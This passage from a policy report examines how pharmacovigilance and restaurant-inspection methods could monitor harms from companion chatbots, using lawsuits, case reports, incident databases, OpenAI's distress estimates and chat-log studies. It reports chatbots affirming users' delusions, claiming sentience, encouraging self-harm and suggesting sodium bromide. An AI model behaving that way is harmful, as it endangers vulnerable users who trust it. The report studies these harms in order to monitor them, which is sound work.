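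The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns ten such questions into a score. The assessor adds 2 points if the event began after the patient took the drug, 1 if the patient improved after stopping it, and 2 if the event returned when the patient took it again. The assessor also adds 2 points if nothing else could explain the event, or subtracts 1 if something else could. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". If the woman with liver damage recovered after stopping the drug and had no other likely cause, her case would score 5, or 6 with laboratory confirmation. Either score would make the drug a probable cause.

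Doctors rarely give a drug again to a patient it has put in hospital, so evidence from rechallenge is scarce. If the patient has died, doctors also can't use dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction subsides. The method is therefore weakest for suicide, the harm that has prompted most chatbot laws.

### Missing reports and sudden floods

Most harms from medicines never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many appeared in spontaneous reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from those systems, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

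An underreporting range of 82% to 98% is too wide for a regulator to correct the count by simple multiplication. A thousand reports would represent about 5,600 harms at the lower rate and 50,000 at the higher.

Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals fail to report adverse drug reactions. The most common reason was a belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Others feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought that one case could add nothing. A 2023 update found that similar attitudes were still common.

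Under-reporting could easily be worse for chatbots than for drugs. A patient on medication usually has a doctor who knows what they take, but nobody may know that a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night. Gailmard and colleagues point out that a reporting system works only if people can recognise a reportable event. Automated monitoring would not catch every case that people fail to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

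Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients and appearance of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet widely used in New Zealand, but kept the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) reported that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 complaints about the drug in the previous 30 years. After critical news coverage, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months, though tests found no fault with the tablets. Some patients may have reacted to the new version, but the change alone is unlikely to explain a yearly rate about 2,000 times higher.

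The European Medicines Agency tells companies to treat reports prompted by news or litigation as ordinary spontaneous reports. This is sensible because a news story may help someone recognise a real injury. But because publicity can prompt reports, a jump in chatbot complaints after a famous lawsuit would be weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

### The lawsuits

The most detailed public accounts of harm come from lawsuits filed by families. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

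OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had violated OpenAI's terms by evading its safeguards. These are also one party's claims. At the end of 2025 the case was still in its early stages, and no court had made a finding about the cause of his death.

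The Character.AI cases have ended without such a finding. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle Megan Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not publish the terms. A settlement isn't an admission, and no jury will now test the families' evidence or the companies' defences.

Families and their lawyers decide which cases reach court. They need a grave injury, a company worth suing and usually a record of the conversations. Lawsuits are therefore unlikely to include people whose relatives never unlocked their phone, or people who lost a job or a marriage but recovered. They also leave out users who had similar conversations and came to no harm, so nobody can calculate the risk of harm from lawsuits.

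The public also sees only parts of the record. OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting Adam's chats selectively and filed the transcripts under seal. The transcripts could contain both the alleged encouragement and the referrals to help, and readers who have only the extracts cannot judge how often each occurred or in what order.

### Cases described by clinicians

Doctors who publish a case have usually examined the patient, so their reports are more reliable about symptoms and medical history. But doctors tend to write up new or striking cases, and they don't always know what the chatbot said.

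In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations. Blood tests confirmed bromide poisoning, but the doctors had no access to his conversations. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide, which makes his account plausible but does not prove what he read.

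Researchers can find less unusual cases by searching health records. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, by the computer scientist Reiter, describes a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use, such as strengthened delusions or mania, among fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. Reiter writes that the chatbots caused these harms, but clinical notes can seldom establish that. The study also misses patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots and people who never saw a psychiatrist.

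### One case, scored as a drug reaction

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case that includes both a medical history and chat logs. The patient was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who took a prescription stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had barely slept for a day and a half when she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. She spent another sleepless night using the chatbot and within hours was in hospital with delusions.

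She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became delusional again, after she stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily.

The Naranjo scale was not designed for chatbots, but it shows which parts of the case are uncertain. The table scores the case twice. The cautious score does not count the recovery or the relapse as evidence that the chatbot caused the harm, because other things changed at the same time. The generous score counts both. The scale's other five questions, such as those on placebo and blood levels, score zero.

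| Question | What the case report shows | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow exposure? | Delusions took hold during heavy use | +2 | +2 |
| Did it ease after exposure stopped? | She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | She relapsed while using chatbots, but also after changes in medication | 0 | +2 |
| Could something else explain it? | Sleep loss and a stimulant could | −1 | −1 |
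| Did objective evidence confirm it? | Hospital staff observed the psychosis | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

The cautious score is fairer because antipsychotics treat delusions regardless of their cause, and stopping the drugs can lead to a relapse whether or not the patient uses a chatbot.

The transcript shows the woman raised the idea of a digital version of her brother and pressed ChatGPT to help find him. ChatGPT first told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but later encouraged her and reassured her that she was not crazy. An investigator can therefore identify the replies that went wrong, and the operator could test whether its current model still gives them.

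But the transcript cannot show whether she would have become psychotic that night without the chatbot, or whether the delusion had begun before she started typing. Its main value to a regulator is as a record of how the product behaved, which can justify a correction even when the medical cause remains uncertain.

### The public databases

Three public collections of reports of harm from AI each depend on someone noticing a case and passing it on. The Human Line Project publishes stories of chatbot harm that people submit or the media have covered. Reiter finds the stories moving but does not know whether they are representative, and notes that most people have never heard of the project. The stories usually give one side's account, without medical records or a reply from the chatbot's operator.

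The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what to include. Its definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near misses, so an entry does not establish that harm occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that uses language models to sort news stories.

Counts from the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor need careful handling, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The database held 1,460 incidents, but 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so what a few people read has a large influence on what it contains. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It groups stories over a rolling four-day window, so a death in April and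 a lawsuit over it in August may appear as separate incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for the same year, with an estimated harm count of 10,014 to 110,025. Almost all of that estimate came from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots. The difference between the raw totals therefore reflects how the databases count more than how many people were harmed.

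Both databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who are willing to go public. A user who slowly withdraws from friends over a year is unlikely to make the news. Neither routinely holds what an investigator would need most, such as the full transcript, the exact model version or the person's medical history.

### Narrow duties and voluntary reports

A government system could collect some of this missing information. Gailmard and colleagues propose that the main AI developers should at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events. Companies that build on the developers' models, as well as users, could report anything else voluntarily. Legislators would review the criteria regularly and widen them if necessary. The argument for starting narrow is that vague or broad duties bury an agency in trivial reports.

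A mandatory reporting duty should begin with actual deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, because covering all distressing conversations would produce too many reports. Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and put weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If OpenAI filed one report a week for each of these users, it alone would submit about 1.3 million reports a week and pass the FDA's 24 million in under five months.

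The proposal needs adjusting for companion chatbots. Its examples of severe events are safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches, and a company could argue that a teenager's suicide is none of these. A workable rule would list the outcomes that must be reported, as the drug rule does. It should also apply to the operator of the service, because the developer of the underlying model may never hear about the user.

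Gailmard and colleagues also want to protect companies that report promptly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They cite NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, under which pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid losing their licences. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot may be the only witness to a mistake, whereas a chatbot operator holds records that a court can order it to produce. The drug rule offers a more modest protection by stating that a report is not an admission of fault. The same provision for chatbots would ease companies' legal worries and leave families free to sue.

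Operators may not learn of the worst outcomes. When a user dies, the operator may see only an inactive account. The regulator would therefore need voluntary reports from relatives, doctors, coroners and teachers, and should forward them so that the operator preserves the records.

### Near misses and repeated failures

Sidhu and colleagues list questions that any such system must settle, and medicine has at least partial answers to several. One is whether to count near misses, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to a user who ignores the advice. The European Medicines Agency allows for reports of medication errors that never reached a patient, where local rules require them. These reports contain the usual elements except an identifiable patient. A reporting system for chatbots could accept near misses in the same form but keep such reports voluntary, since an operator's filters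 may catch thousands a day.

When the same failure recurs in many conversations, a chatbot regulator could take a separate report for each person, as drug-safety systems do, and give those reports a shared fault number. If one update led a chatbot to encourage delusions in 40 people, the regulator would have 40 reports and one fault to investigate. It would also have to check for duplicates, because a person's mother, psychiatrist and lawyer might all report the same case.

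Sidhu and colleagues also ask how much a first report should explain. In its template, the European Commission asks for a likely cause first and the definitive cause in a final report, while the OECD asks for detailed categories from the start. The Commission's approach suits chatbots better, because a grieving parent can describe what happened but cannot diagnose a fault in a model.

Privacy is harder to protect in chatbot reports than in drug reports. A drug company can replace a patient's name with a code, but a long conversation may identify someone through their school, their job or the people they mention. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from anonymised data. It is safest to leave the transcript out of the initial report and have the operator preserve it, so that investigators can request it under strict rules.

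### What a chatbot report should contain

Sidhu and colleagues provide a template for reporting AI incidents of all kinds. Its useful features include a label that marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But it includes fields for details that few users could supply, such as the model's architecture, and its initial form has no specific question about a person's earlier illness or whether the harm eased when they stopped using the system. The draft below combines the template's approach with the drug report.

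| Field | What to enter | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Report history | First or follow-up report; case number; date the operator learned of the event | Regulator and operator |
| Person affected | Age band and a code in place of a name; blank for a near miss | Reporter |
| Reporter | Contact details, relationship to the person, and whether the knowledge is first-hand | Reporter |
| Service | Name of the chatbot and of the account or character used | Reporter |
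| Harm | What happened, when, and whether it led to death, a suicide attempt, hospital care or lasting disability | Reporter or clinician |
| Pattern of use | First and last use, usual hours per week, and any recent change | Operator, with the reporter's account |
| Version | Model, hidden instructions, memory settings and date of the last update | Operator |
| Chatbot's conduct | Standard codes, such as "agreed with a delusion" or "gave crisis contacts" | Operator, checked by the regulator |
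| Transcript | Whether it exists, who holds it and whether any part is missing | Operator or family |
| Stopping and resuming | Whether the harm eased after use stopped, and whether it returned | Reporter or clinician |
| Other possible causes | Earlier illness, medicines, drugs or alcohol, sleep loss, bereavement, other online services | Clinician or family |
| Related cases | Shared fault number and any suspected duplicates | Regulator |
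| Action taken | Warning, account change, rollback or none, with dates | Operator |

An initial report would have to identify only the person affected, the reporter, the service and the harm, to match the four elements of a drug report. A parent could fill those in within minutes. The operator would then have 15 days to add the chatbot's version, how the person used it and what it did, and to confirm that it had preserved the transcript. Every entry would be labelled known, estimated or unknown, so that an investigator could tell a date in the operator's logs from a relative's best guess.

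## Statistics from pooled reports and chat logs

A regulator with thousands of reports in a common format can look for patterns that no single case would reveal. Chat logs can also show harms that nobody reported, because an operator can search millions of conversations for signs of distress.

### Finding a signal

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they compare its reports with those on other medicines. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

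PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For the product under suspicion, a is the number of reports that mention a particular harm and b is the number that do not. For all other products, c and d are the same two counts. Suppose a regulator has these reports on chatbots:

| | Mention self-harm | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One companion chatbot | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 100 (c) | 4,900 (d) | 5,000 |

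Self-harm appears in 10% of the reports on the companion chatbot and 2% of the reports on the others, so the PRR is 5.

In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis, then at Britain's medicines regulator, proposed that a ratio deserves attention if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The invented chatbot easily meets these conditions, with a chi-squared of about 51. The three researchers applied the rule to 15 new drugs and found 481 combinations of drug and event that met it. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation.

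A PRR of 5 does not mean that users of the companion chatbot are five times as likely to harm themselves. The companion chatbot could even have fewer self-harm reports per user than the other chatbots. If it had 10 million users and the others had 20 million in total, the regulator would have received 2 self-harm reports per million users for the companion chatbot and 5 per million for the others.

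The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to self-harm. Suppose 100 of the companion chatbot's other reports were about a billing fault. If the operator had fixed the fault before anyone complained, the PRR would have been 10. Publicity can hide a signal too. If a lawsuit prompted 900 more self-harm reports about other chatbots, the PRR would drop to about 0.6.

Even a stable, high ratio wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because people who are already suicidal may prefer a service that offers companionship. The PRR is best used to decide what to investigate first. It also needs a varied set of reports. If operators had to report only deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, self-harm would dominate the reports on every service, and a regulator would learn little from the ratio. Voluntary reports of other problems would provide a baseline for comparison.

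### Checking a signal against health records

The FDA can test some drug signals in Sentinel, a system for searching insurance claims and other health records. The agency sends the same query to each participating insurer or health system, which runs it on its own computers and normally returns only summary results. Sentinel is a form of active surveillance, in which the regulator looks for harm without waiting for reports. The records include people who took a drug and came to no harm, so the FDA can estimate how often harm occurs among the drug's users, which it can't do from spontaneous reports alone.

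After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative. It then used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs. Gastrointestinal bleeding occurred 1.6 times per 100,000 days of use with dabigatran and 3.5 times with warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and probably seldom reported it, whereas dabigatran was new.

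That analysis did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In a later study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, the FDA found that dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin users, but about 28% more major gastrointestinal bleeding. The health records contradicted the general alarm but supported some of the concern for older patients.

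Sentinel cannot do the same for chatbots, because insurance claims do not record who uses chatbots. A regulator could copy its design by sending one query to every large operator and collecting only totals. But each operator would be calculating figures about its own product, unlike the insurers in Sentinel, which did not make dabigatran, so the regulator would need the power to check the work. Operators' logs also contain little about what happened to users afterwards, and linking the logs to hospital records would require identifying people.

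### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The head counts in the last column are calculated from the newsletter Platformer's figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
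|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. They are based on what people typed, not on diagnoses, and they cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. About 5% of American adults said in a 2023 federal survey that they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

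OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method can greatly change such low figures. To catch a useful share of real cases, its system must also flag some people who are not at risk. The company did not publish either error rate alongside the estimates. With both, a reader could correct the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

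Suppose 0.15% was the uncorrected share of users flagged for suicidal planning, and the system detected 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.125%, or 1 million people. If it wrongly flagged 0.10%, the true share would be about 0.063%, or 500,000 people. One more false alarm per 2,000 users would halve the estimate.

OpenAI's next updates gave no new estimate of distress, though *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the 0.15% share had stayed the same, user growth alone would have added 150,000 people to the weekly total.

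In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a change that lets the system connect warning signs across separate conversations. The updated system should detect people the old one missed, so a higher figure after May would not necessarily mean that more users were in distress. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

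OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, focused on their habits. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. Measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with similar teenagers who didn't see one.

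### Millions of conversations, read by software

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab produced the largest published study of emotional use of chatbots. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. They had a language model classify the conversations using 25 questions, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

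The researchers studied unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, those who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. About 6,000 remained after they excluded people who did not chat mainly in English. Even in this group, most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they made up more than half of all conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide the people a regulator most needs to know about.

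The results may not apply to people who type, use other languages or prefer companion apps. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they present the output as descriptive statistics, not a precise account of individual conversations.

Software that checks each message separately, and flags the whole conversation if any message triggers it, is more likely to flag long conversations by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 200, it would wrongly flag about 5% of ten-message conversations and 63% of 200-message ones. Heavy users would then look more troubled because they write more. For the 3 million conversations, the researchers avoided this by having the model classify each conversation as a whole.

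They also ran a 28-day trial. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed it. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were less lonely but socialised less by the end of the trial. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether either change would have happened without it.

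Participants who used the chatbot most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But they chose how long to spend beyond the required five minutes a day, so Phang and colleagues cannot tell whether heavy use isolated people or isolated people used the chatbot more.

### Nineteen people who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead studied a few severe cases in detail. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, the group that collects stories of chatbot harm.

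The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A Google language model then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. In a test on 560 messages, the model's scores agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes and was close to chance on the code for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

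Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 suicide flags and 82 of 133 violence flags, so 15% of the suicide flags and 38% of the violence flags were false. The proportion of false flags would probably be higher in ordinary chatbot conversations, where real cases are much rarer. The researchers did not read every message the model had not flagged, so they could not tell how many cases it missed.

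After suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time. In about 10% of cases, or roughly seven, they encouraged or enabled self-harm. The paper gives conflicting numbers for violence. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the introduction and a figure caption, but in 17% according to the main text. The caption lists 16.7% as the share of replies that discouraged violence, so the main text probably uses that number by mistake.

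None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs that showed no delusions. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, which OpenAI no longer offers in the ChatGPT app. The study is most useful for showing which kinds of reply recur in severe cases, so that regulators and operators can test for them.

### Why a rising referral count proves little

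California's annual count of crisis referrals has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's estimates and comes with less information for correcting them. In the invented figures below, each flagged person receives one referral.

| Scenario | Users | Users at risk | Share detected | Correct referrals | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
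| More users | 15 million | 150,000 | 50% | 75,000 | 15,000 | 90,000 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| More false alarms | 10 million | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| More people at risk | 10 million | 160,000 | 50% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Risk doubles, detection worsens | 10 million | 200,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

Four changes each raise the total by half, but users are in more danger in only one of them. Even then the chatbot may not be responsible, since a recession could also put more users in danger. In the last row, the number of people at risk doubles but the published total does not change. The count can also put an operator at a disadvantage for improving its detection, because its product will appear more dangerous.

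This is a practical problem for California's first reports, which will cover 2026, the year in which OpenAI changed how ChatGPT detects risk.

To make the count usable, operators should publish the number of referrals, the number of people referred and the exact number of users, all broken down by age group and model version. Conversations are a less reliable denominator than users because they vary so much in length. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had 14 messages but the average had about 82. Total messages or hours of use would help show whether people were simply talking to the chatbot more.

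Operators should also publish how many at-risk users their systems miss and how many other users they flag by mistake. To measure this, clinicians would have to label a sample of conversations, including some that the system did not flag. A purely random sample would be inefficient because, at OpenAI's estimated rate, 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thinking. The clinicians could instead read more of the messages that scored just below the threshold for flagging, then weight the results to represent all traffic.

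Missed cases are a realistic worry. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no parental alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate, as 凤凰网 reported.

When an operator changes its detection system, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a month. If the new version flagged 30% more people, readers would know how much of the next year's increase to attribute to the change in detection.

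### Separating harm from growth

Even a well-measured referral rate measures how many users are in distress, not how well the chatbot treats them. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two. They estimated that American conversations in which people sought help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total failures therefore increased by about two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

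The method is sound, but the inputs are weak. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every major chatbot throughout both years, so the threefold rise in exposure they found reflects growth in users, and their method could not have detected a change in the share who were suicidal. They took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the true number of failures may be much lower. The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that the harm was "mitigating", meaning that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In 32% of cases, the trend was too uncertain to classify.

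### Phases borrowed from public health

During an epidemic, health officials have to act before they have accurate case counts, so they often describe the situation in broad phases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose doing the same for harms from AI. Experts would place each type of harm in one of six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
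|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though some may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Cases continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep cases few and mild |

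The phase would guide the response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

The researchers tried the idea on self-driving cars, using 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, and more than half of the months had no incidents. They could check this patchy record against the collision reports and mileage that California requires from companies testing such cars. They concluded that statistical models could not reliably determine the phase alone and that experts should decide with the models' help. Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on GitHub.

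Abraham and colleagues did not apply the phases to companion chatbots, which would be hard to place with current data. Someone following the lawsuits might choose "rapid expansion and unmitigated", but the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues fit "endemic and mitigated" better. Choosing between them requires the number of users and a consistent measure of harm, which California already had for self-driving cars. Mandatory reporting therefore has to come before the classification, although the proposal lists it as a response that a phase might trigger.

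The phases could still help a regulator explain a judgement to the public and revise it openly. But the word "mitigated" could mislead, because the number of deaths can grow while the rate falls.

### Privacy

All of these statistics require software, and sometimes people, to examine conversations that users believed were private. This monitoring may also discourage people from seeking help, especially if they fear that a message about suicide will bring the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that human reviewers may see the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, but that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

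Automated analysis reduces the intrusion on users' privacy but does not eliminate it. Phang and colleagues kept only the classifiers' labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. A record that someone is "potentially dependent" on a chatbot is sensitive even without the conversations that led to it.

These concerns apply much more to detecting distress than to publishing totals. California already requires operators to respond to suicidal users, so they must detect them. Adding the number of users and the system's error rates to an annual report would expose nobody, as long as small services withheld figures that covered only a handful of people. Measuring error rates would require clinicians to read some conversations, but a few thousand with names removed would be enough. The objection is more persuasive for a service that encrypts chats so that even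 its operator can't read them. Such a service should be allowed to detect risk on the user's device and send back only a count.

Researchers need more detail than totals provide, and they currently depend on companies or volunteers for it. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the gap in knowledge to deliberate secrecy by technology companies. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. Their own study relied on logs donated by users, whose consent did not cover the relatives and friends they had discussed. The researchers removed identifying details and did not release the full logs.

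A project in August 2026 showed that companies can share more than they usually do. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic, then released a privacy-preserving dataset called MHUsage and a template of the legal agreements it had signed. But participation was voluntary, so a company with worse results could decline.

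Regulators should require totals and error rates from every large operator, and let approved researchers run queries on the operators' systems without copying the conversations. Access to full transcripts should require the user's consent or an investigation into a particular case.

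## Inspections and undercover tests

Inspectors can check a product themselves, without relying on what users, relatives and companies choose to pass on in reports and chat logs. Restaurant inspections provide some of the best evidence of what such checks find and miss, because health departments visit thousands of kitchens a year and publish the results.

### A restaurant inspection from arrival to closure

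In Los Angeles County, a health inspector arrives unannounced, shows identification and asks for consent to enter the kitchen. If the owner refuses or delays entry, the inspector schedules a compliance review, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Restaurant and Retail Food Inspections*. The inspector starts with the riskiest area, usually where staff prepare food, and looks for anything that needs immediate correction, such as overflowing sewage. The inspector then checks food temperatures, storage, cleaning, and whether employees understand their tasks.

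A restaurant's score starts at 100. Inspectors deduct 1 point for a non-critical violation, 2 for a minor critical one and 4 for a major critical one (Makofske 2018, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*). Since 2017, they have deducted 11 points each for three of the major violations. A score of 90 or more earns an A, and most restaurants must display their grade in the window.

Staff must correct any major critical violation before the inspector leaves, or the county suspends the restaurant's permit. Even if they correct it, the inspector schedules another visit within 14 days to see whether the correction has lasted.

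Las Vegas inspectors add up demerits instead of deducting points, giving 5 for a critical violation and 3 for a major one, according to Makofske's *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2020). Up to 10 demerits earns an A, 11 to 20 a B and 21 to 40 a C, while more than 40 closes the restaurant. A kitchen with two critical violations and one major one would have 13 demerits and a B. If any of those violations were repeated from its previous inspection, it would drop to a C. Inspectors return within 15 business days of a B or C, and a restaurant with a C must close if it gets more than 10 demerits on the return visit. Inspectors close a restaurant immediately for some hazards, such as a lack of hot water, whatever its score.

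Los Angeles County inspects each food business one to three times a year, depending on what it serves. A drug store that sells packaged snacks counts as low risk and a sushi restaurant as high risk. A chatbot regulator could similarly test services more often if they admit children, remember past conversations or encourage intimacy. Because a chatbot can change overnight, a major update should also trigger a test.

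### What a warning changes

Many Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls contain several restaurants, and an inspector often visits more than one in a single trip. Only the first inspection is sure to be a surprise, because staff at the other restaurants may hear that an inspector is in the building. They have an average of 84 minutes before their own inspections begin.

Makofske used this pattern to measure the effect of a warning. The data covered 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and early 2020. Every restaurant had been inspected first on at least one visit and later on at least one other, so Makofske could compare each restaurant with itself. When inspectors came to a restaurant first, they gave it 21% more demerits and found 31% more critical violations than when they came to it later.

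On a simple average, kitchens that inspectors visited first received 46% more demerits. Some of that gap arises because inspectors tend to visit different kinds of restaurant first, so it is important to compare visits to the same restaurant.

The types of violation also suggest that kitchens use the warning to tidy up. Inspectors who arrived by surprise found about 26% more lapses that a manager could fix by reminding staff of the rules, such as failing to wash hands. For problems that take longer to fix, such as faulty plumbing or pests, the difference was 5% and statistically close to zero. Makofske also checked whether inspectors became tired and less thorough as the day went on, but the result barely changed when the comparison included only later inspections that began within an hour of the start of a shift.

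Makofske's earlier study of Los Angeles County found a smaller effect. It covered 9,545 inspections and compared days when inspectors visited only one restaurant in a building with days when they visited several. On the single-visit days, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more major critical ones. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first restaurant inspected on a multiple-visit day also had no warning. The county recorded only the date of each inspection, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant that was.

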